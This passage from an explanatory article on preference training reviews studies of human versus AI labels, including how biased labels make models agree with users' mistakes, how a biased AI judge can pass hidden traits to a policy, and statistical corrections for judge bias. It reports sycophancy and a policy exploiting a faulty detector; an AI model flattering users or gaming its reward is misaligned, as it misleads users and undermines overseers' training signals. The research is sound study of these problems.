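The second experiment tested whether these scores predict how behavior changes. The researchers sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher mean reward. For each prompt, they then sampled answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 8B without preference training, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version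 without preference training.

The test supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a full training run. Part of the result follows from the test's design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The result is still informative because scores on answers that one model was instructed to write predicted what would happen with another model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues also warn that instructions to agree may have produced a more encouraging style, which the reward models could have scored higher regardless of agreement. They didn't control for length or sentiment.

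None of the reward models in this experiment learned from AI labels, so it tests the effect of a bias in preferences without comparing people with AI judges. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from written rules or AI models, which could avoid annotators' biases. But their theorems apply to any labeler, so an AI judge that favored agreement would affect a policy in the same way as people who did.

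The source of the labels may still make a difference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. If they are right, votes from chatbot users should produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent annotators. An AI judge would also be independent in this sense when other people write the prompts, although it could share their misconceptions.

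They also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents training from increasing agreement. It is a penalty on each agreeing answer of

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{M_1}{M_0}$$

whenever this is positive. In the worked example, the corresponding penalty for the AI-label policy would be 0.20, which cancels the learned taste for the feature and leaves the share at 20%. Their mitigation results are theoretical. In practice, the penalty would need a reliable detector of agreement, and training against a faulty detector could teach the policy to exploit its mistakes.

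### Why Google's policies could still be so similar

All this seems to conflict with the study by Lee and colleagues. Their AI labels differed from the human labels on a fifth to a third of pairs, and their nominal β is close to the value that gives the widest gap in the worked example. Yet raters liked the two policies' summaries and helpful answers about equally, and the summaries were almost the same length.

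The main explanation is probably that random disagreement has no consistent direction for training to amplify. Two labelers who each pick the better answer 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, disagree on 32% of pairs, but training on enough labels from either one produces the same policy. The labelers who favored a feature 52% and 55% of the time might disagree on as few as 3% of pairs, yet the policies trained on their labels could end up 39 points apart.

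Shared preferences also make policies more alike. For example, both of Google's policies learned to write longer summaries. If both reward models strongly rewarded some quality, training could have pushed both policies close to the limit of that quality, as in the last row of the worked example.

The optimization may also have been weaker than the nominal β suggests. Lee and colleagues trained for eight epochs and then kept one of several saved versions of each policy, so neither policy was necessarily close to the exact solution. The policies did differ in their harmless rates, by 12 points. Amplification might have contributed to that gap, but they didn't measure how strongly each set of labels favored particular features, such as refusing.

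In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the AI judge. The resulting sets of labels matched human choices at similar rates, 76.1% and 78.0%, but raters clearly preferred one of the policies trained on them. Lee and colleagues suggest that small gains in agreement with people may lead to noticeable improvements in the policy. However, sets of labels with these agreement rates could differ from each other on anywhere between 2% and 46% of pairs, so the difference in the labels may not have been small.

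### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

An AI judge may also have preferences unrelated to the task. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether these can reach a policy through the judge's scores alone. Their policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The researchers scored the lists with a judge that they had given a preference for a particular animal. The lists could not include the animals' names, and the policies never saw any text from the judge.

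The judge was a copy of the policy's model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal. It scored each list by the probability it gave to that text. The training method, GRPO, compares eight attempts at the same prompt and reinforces the ones with higher scores. Kim and Choi paired every run with another in which the judge favored a different animal, then measured whether the two policies' own preferences had diverged.

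The experiment covered 48 settings, combining two models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two were excluded because too few of the lists followed the rules. In 17 of the 48 settings, the policy's preference moved toward the judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount.

The trait passed from the judges to the policies through incidental patterns in the scores. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and naming an animal in a judge's instructions changed the size of the numbers the judge scored highly. When Kim and Choi trained both policies in a pair on the average of the two judges' scores, which removes only the difference between the judges, the transfer disappeared in both settings they checked.

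The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings, and the policy's choice of animal shifted in two of them, by around a percentage point. With that many tests, those shifts could be due to chance. These results are evidence that an unintended preference can reach a policy, but not that training turns it into a large change in behavior.

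Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges biased toward being rude, harsh or persuasive. Seven of the 12 settings showed transfer at some point in training. Six showed it at the end, four in the judge's direction and two in the opposite direction. The choices implied by the policies' probabilities moved in the judge's direction in three settings, by at most one percentage point. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a biased judge can pass on traits through preference labels alone.

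Transfer seems to require a close match between judge and policy. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting with a judge from the other model family, or in 16 combinations with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some from the policy's own family. The scores did reflect these judges' preferences, but the judges favored different lists from the ones that would have changed the policy's behavior. Human labelers presumably have even less in common with a policy, so this kind of transfer is probably specific to AI feedback.

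It is also unlikely to have mattered in Google's main comparison, where the judge was a much larger model than the policy. It is most likely to matter when a model learns from its own judgments. Lee and colleagues tested this arrangement in a helpful-dialogue experiment, using the same model as the judge and the starting policy. But their judge rated the quality of answers, while Kim and Choi's scored how probable a text was, so Kim and Choi's results may not carry over to ordinary ratings.

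## What happens when human and AI labels are combined?

When Google researchers added AI labels to human ones, the resulting model was no better than one trained on human labels alone. Pooling the two kinds of label leaves some of the AI judge's bias in the result, and more of it remains as the judge's share of the labels grows. Statistical methods can remove the bias by comparing the judge's labels with a small set of human labels. These methods have improved small models, but most of the experiments simulated the differences between people and AI judges with random errors or other AI models. Developers mix human and AI labels in practice but disclose little about the proportions.

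### Google's mixed training set

Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels for summarization, where their human-label and AI-label policies had tied. They generated summaries of randomly chosen Reddit posts with the human-label policy and the base policy, collected preference labels from PaLM 2 Large, and trained one reward model on both the human-labeled and AI-labeled sets. Their description doesn't make clear whether PaLM 2 Large labeled the new summaries or pairs that people had already labeled. If it labeled the existing pairs, the AI labels added judgments without adding new summaries.

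Raters preferred the mixed-label policy to the base policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Against the human-label policy directly, the mixed-label policy won 48% of the time. It did slightly worse after adjusting for length. Its win rate over the base policy was then 61%, compared with 67% for the human-label policy, and it won 46% of direct comparisons between the two. The test provides no evidence that the AI labels helped, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

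Lee and colleagues thought two other setups might do better, but they tried neither. The first was to train on AI labels, then have people compare answers from the improved policy and train again on those labels. The AI labels would already have taught the obvious improvements, so people would be judging answers close to the ones the final model will give. The second was to collect far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels cost much less, but this has a drawback if the labels are simply pooled.

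### Why pooling leaves a bias

Take the earlier worked example, in which people choose the answer with some feature 52% of the time and an AI judge chooses it 55% of the time. If people label n pairs and the judge labels N similar pairs, the pooled set favors the feature by too much:

$$\text{pooled share} - \text{human share} = \frac{N}{n+N}\,\left(p_{\text{AI}}-p_{\text{human}}\right)$$

With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels, the pooled share is 54.7%, so nine tenths of the judge's three-point bias remains. Collecting ten times as many labels of each kind would not change the share. Training can then amplify the bias. At β = 10 in that example, training on the pooled set produces a policy with the feature in 62% of its answers, compared with 65% for AI labels alone and 36% for human labels alone.

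The alternative is to measure the bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. The judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people labeled. If it favors the feature in 56% of those pairs and people favor it in 52.5%, its measured bias is 3.5 points. Subtracting that from the judge's 55% on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 51.5%.

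*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this kind of estimate is right on average at any sample size. But its variance has two parts:

$$\frac{p_{\text{AI}}\,(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{N} + \frac{d-(p_{\text{AI}}-p_{\text{human}})^2}{n}$$

where d is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree. More AI labels shrink the first part. Only more human labels, or a judge that agrees with people more often, can shrink the second.

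The table gives the typical error of several methods in the example, in percentage points, when the judge disagrees with people on 22% of pairs. (Typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, which counts both bias and chance.)

| Method | Judge's bias is 3 points | Judge's bias is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pooled labels | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Full correction | 1.6 | 1.6 |
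| Full correction, AI labels weighted to minimize variance | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Partial correction, ideal setting | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With this much disagreement, plain correction is no better than discarding the AI labels, because the estimate of the judge's bias is as noisy as the human labels. If the judge disagreed on only 10% of pairs, the error would fall to 1.1 points. Weighting the AI labels well reduces the error about as much as increasing the number of human labels from 1,000 to 1,390. Even with unlimited AI labels, the error would still be about 1.3 points.

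*ABC-Align* gets below that floor by leaving some of the bias in. It removes a fraction a of the judge's bias, and the best fraction when AI labels are abundant is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where B is the size of the bias and S is the part of the variance in human labels that the judge's labels can't predict. A large bias or a large human-labeled set calls for nearly full correction, and a small bias makes it better to trust the judge. In the example a is about 0.85 for a three-point bias and 0.4 for a one-point bias. The table assumes that B and S are known exactly, whereas a real developer has to estimate them from the same scarce human labels, which ABC-Align does as training goes on.

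The calculation also suggests why Google's mixed set didn't help. With 92,000 human pairs, the typical error from human labels alone would be under 0.2 points. If the judge had supplied as many labels as people did and had a bias of one point, pooling would have added half a point of error. A real reward model learns many features at once, so these figures are only a rough guide, but AI labels can help most when human labels are few.

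### Correcting the loss during training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the training of a policy. Their first method changes DPO as follows:

1. People label a small set of n pairs, and the AI judge labels a larger set of N pairs.
2. The judge also labels the n pairs that people labeled.
3. The training program computes the usual DPO loss on the large set, using the judge's labels.
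4. On the small set it computes the loss twice, once with each kind of label. The average difference estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss.
5. It subtracts that difference and trains the policy on what remains.

In symbols, the corrected loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}^{(N)} - \left[L_{\text{AI}}^{(n)} - L_{\text{human}}^{(n)}\right]$$

If different models wrote the answers in the small and large sets, step 4 also weights each human-labeled pair by how much more likely its answers are under the large set's model than under the small set's, so that the small set can represent the large one.

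The guarantees require that the human-labeled pairs be independent samples, that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the kind of policy being trained be able to represent the ideal one. The probability ratios used as weights must also stay within fixed limits, which is hard to ensure with long answers. If one model gives each of 200 words a 5% higher probability than the other, the ratio for the whole answer exceeds 17,000, and a few pairs could dominate the correction. The method is much safer when the same model writes the answers in both sets.

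Under these assumptions, Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much less reward the trained policy receives than the ideal one. One term in the bound shrinks as AI labels accumulate. Another is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is how often the judge and people disagree, so a judge that agrees with people more often reduces the number of human labels needed. A third comes from errors in the estimated weights and vanishes when the weights are known.

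Their second method drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which directly maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answers to the base policy's. The judge estimates that probability, and the human-labeled pairs correct the estimate. Errors in the judge and the weights matter mainly through their product, so getting either one nearly right limits the effect of errors in the other.

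### What the corrected policies did

Xia and colleagues tested the DPO version on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the main tests, they took human-labeled datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge and a 30-billion-parameter one stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows how often AI evaluators preferred each policy's answers to reference answers when the policies answered with little randomness.

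| Test | Base policy | Pooled labels | Corrected | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between pooled and fully trusted labels in the first two tests, and 60% in the third.

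The first two results are weak evidence about the biases that matter most in real AI labels. Randomly flipping labels only weakens preferences. With about a third of the pooled labels wrong, a 60 to 40 preference becomes roughly 53 to 47. The correction restores the lost strength, and a larger β might have recovered some of it without any correction. The third test is better evidence because a weak judge's biases are presumably consistent, but the "human" labels in that test came from the same model that evaluated the final policies.

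These comparisons also lack a policy trained only on the trusted fifth of the labels. They show that correcting is better than pooling, but not that the AI labels added anything to the human ones.

The gain was smaller when the judge was better. In a summarization test of the IPO version, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b provided labels in place of human annotators. The two models agreed on 78% of pairs, about the same rate as PaLM 2 and the human annotators in Google's study. Pooled labels gave a win rate of 77.6%. Correction raised it to 79.0%, and also giving the trusted labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%. Using trusted labels for every pair gave 84.3%.

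In a related experiment, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labeled HH-RLHF pairs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, the DPO policy trained on the probe's labels lost to one trained on 50,000 original human labels, but with IPO the policy trained on the probe's labels won. Whether machine-made labels can replace most of the human ones may depend on how sensitive the training method is to wrong labels.

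All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct, so they would also restore any preference the labelers share, such as one for long answers. In the RLTHF experiments, Xu and colleagues instead got better policies by letting a reward model overrule some of the human labels. The survey by Liu and colleagues raises the prior question of whether the target should be an average over all labelers, the view of a particular group, or a separate set of preferences for each person. Correcting the policy doesn't settle this, because it only moves the policy toward the preferences of whoever labeled the small set.

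### Choosing which pairs people label

Researchers can also ask people to label only the pairs where their judgment helps most. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) let a model keep its own labels where its judgments are consistent and request trusted labels for other pairs. They report average improvements of 8% to 13% on three reasoning benchmarks. Those tasks mostly have right answers, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste, where a model can be consistent and still disagree with people.

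An AI judge that looks unbiased on a balanced sample can still be biased on the pairs a selection method picks. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to requests for advice and underrates them by the same amount in coding. These errors cancel on a balanced sample, but the bias returns if the method picks mostly advice questions. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem and presents a method for choosing pairs that help separate people's preferences from the judge's deviations. In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the method reduced a proxy for the loss in policy quality by 29% compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs.

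### Who labels the data now

The price gap between human and AI labels has widened. Lee and colleagues estimated that a summary comparison cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4. By 2026, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, a human preference label cost $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label cost less than $0.01. At those prices, even the modest benefit of a well-weighted correction is worth more than the AI labels cost. In the example above, 10,000 AI labels would cost at most $100 and add as much as about 390 extra human labels, which would cost at least $390.

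Lambert shares the common view that human labels are noisier and AI labels more biased. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. Models now write most of the example answers used in fine-tuning, but Lambert reports that the leading labs still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Academic studies that find the two kinds of label interchangeable may miss something that developers see in their products, or the labs may be paying for a benefit that nobody has measured publicly.

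Some developers have described how they combine human and AI labels. NVIDIA's Nemotron models use human preference data from the vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models. For the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people labeled a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those preferences labeled a "silver" set. The developers trained a reward model on the silver labels, looked for pairs like the ones it got wrong, and had those labeled next. In a second stage, that reward model and another trained only on verified human labels selected further data with no more human work. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) replaces human raters, for research purposes, with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

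Companies still buy human comparisons from specialist vendors. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At $1 to $10 a label, that would pay for 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Buyers throw out more of the early batches while they and the vendor refine the instructions, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. Timing is part of the difficulty, because the most useful comparisons are between answers from a recent version of the model in training. Companies also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, and some apps collect preferences directly by showing users two answers.

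Outsiders can't check much of this. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI preference labels used to train the latest models is unknown.
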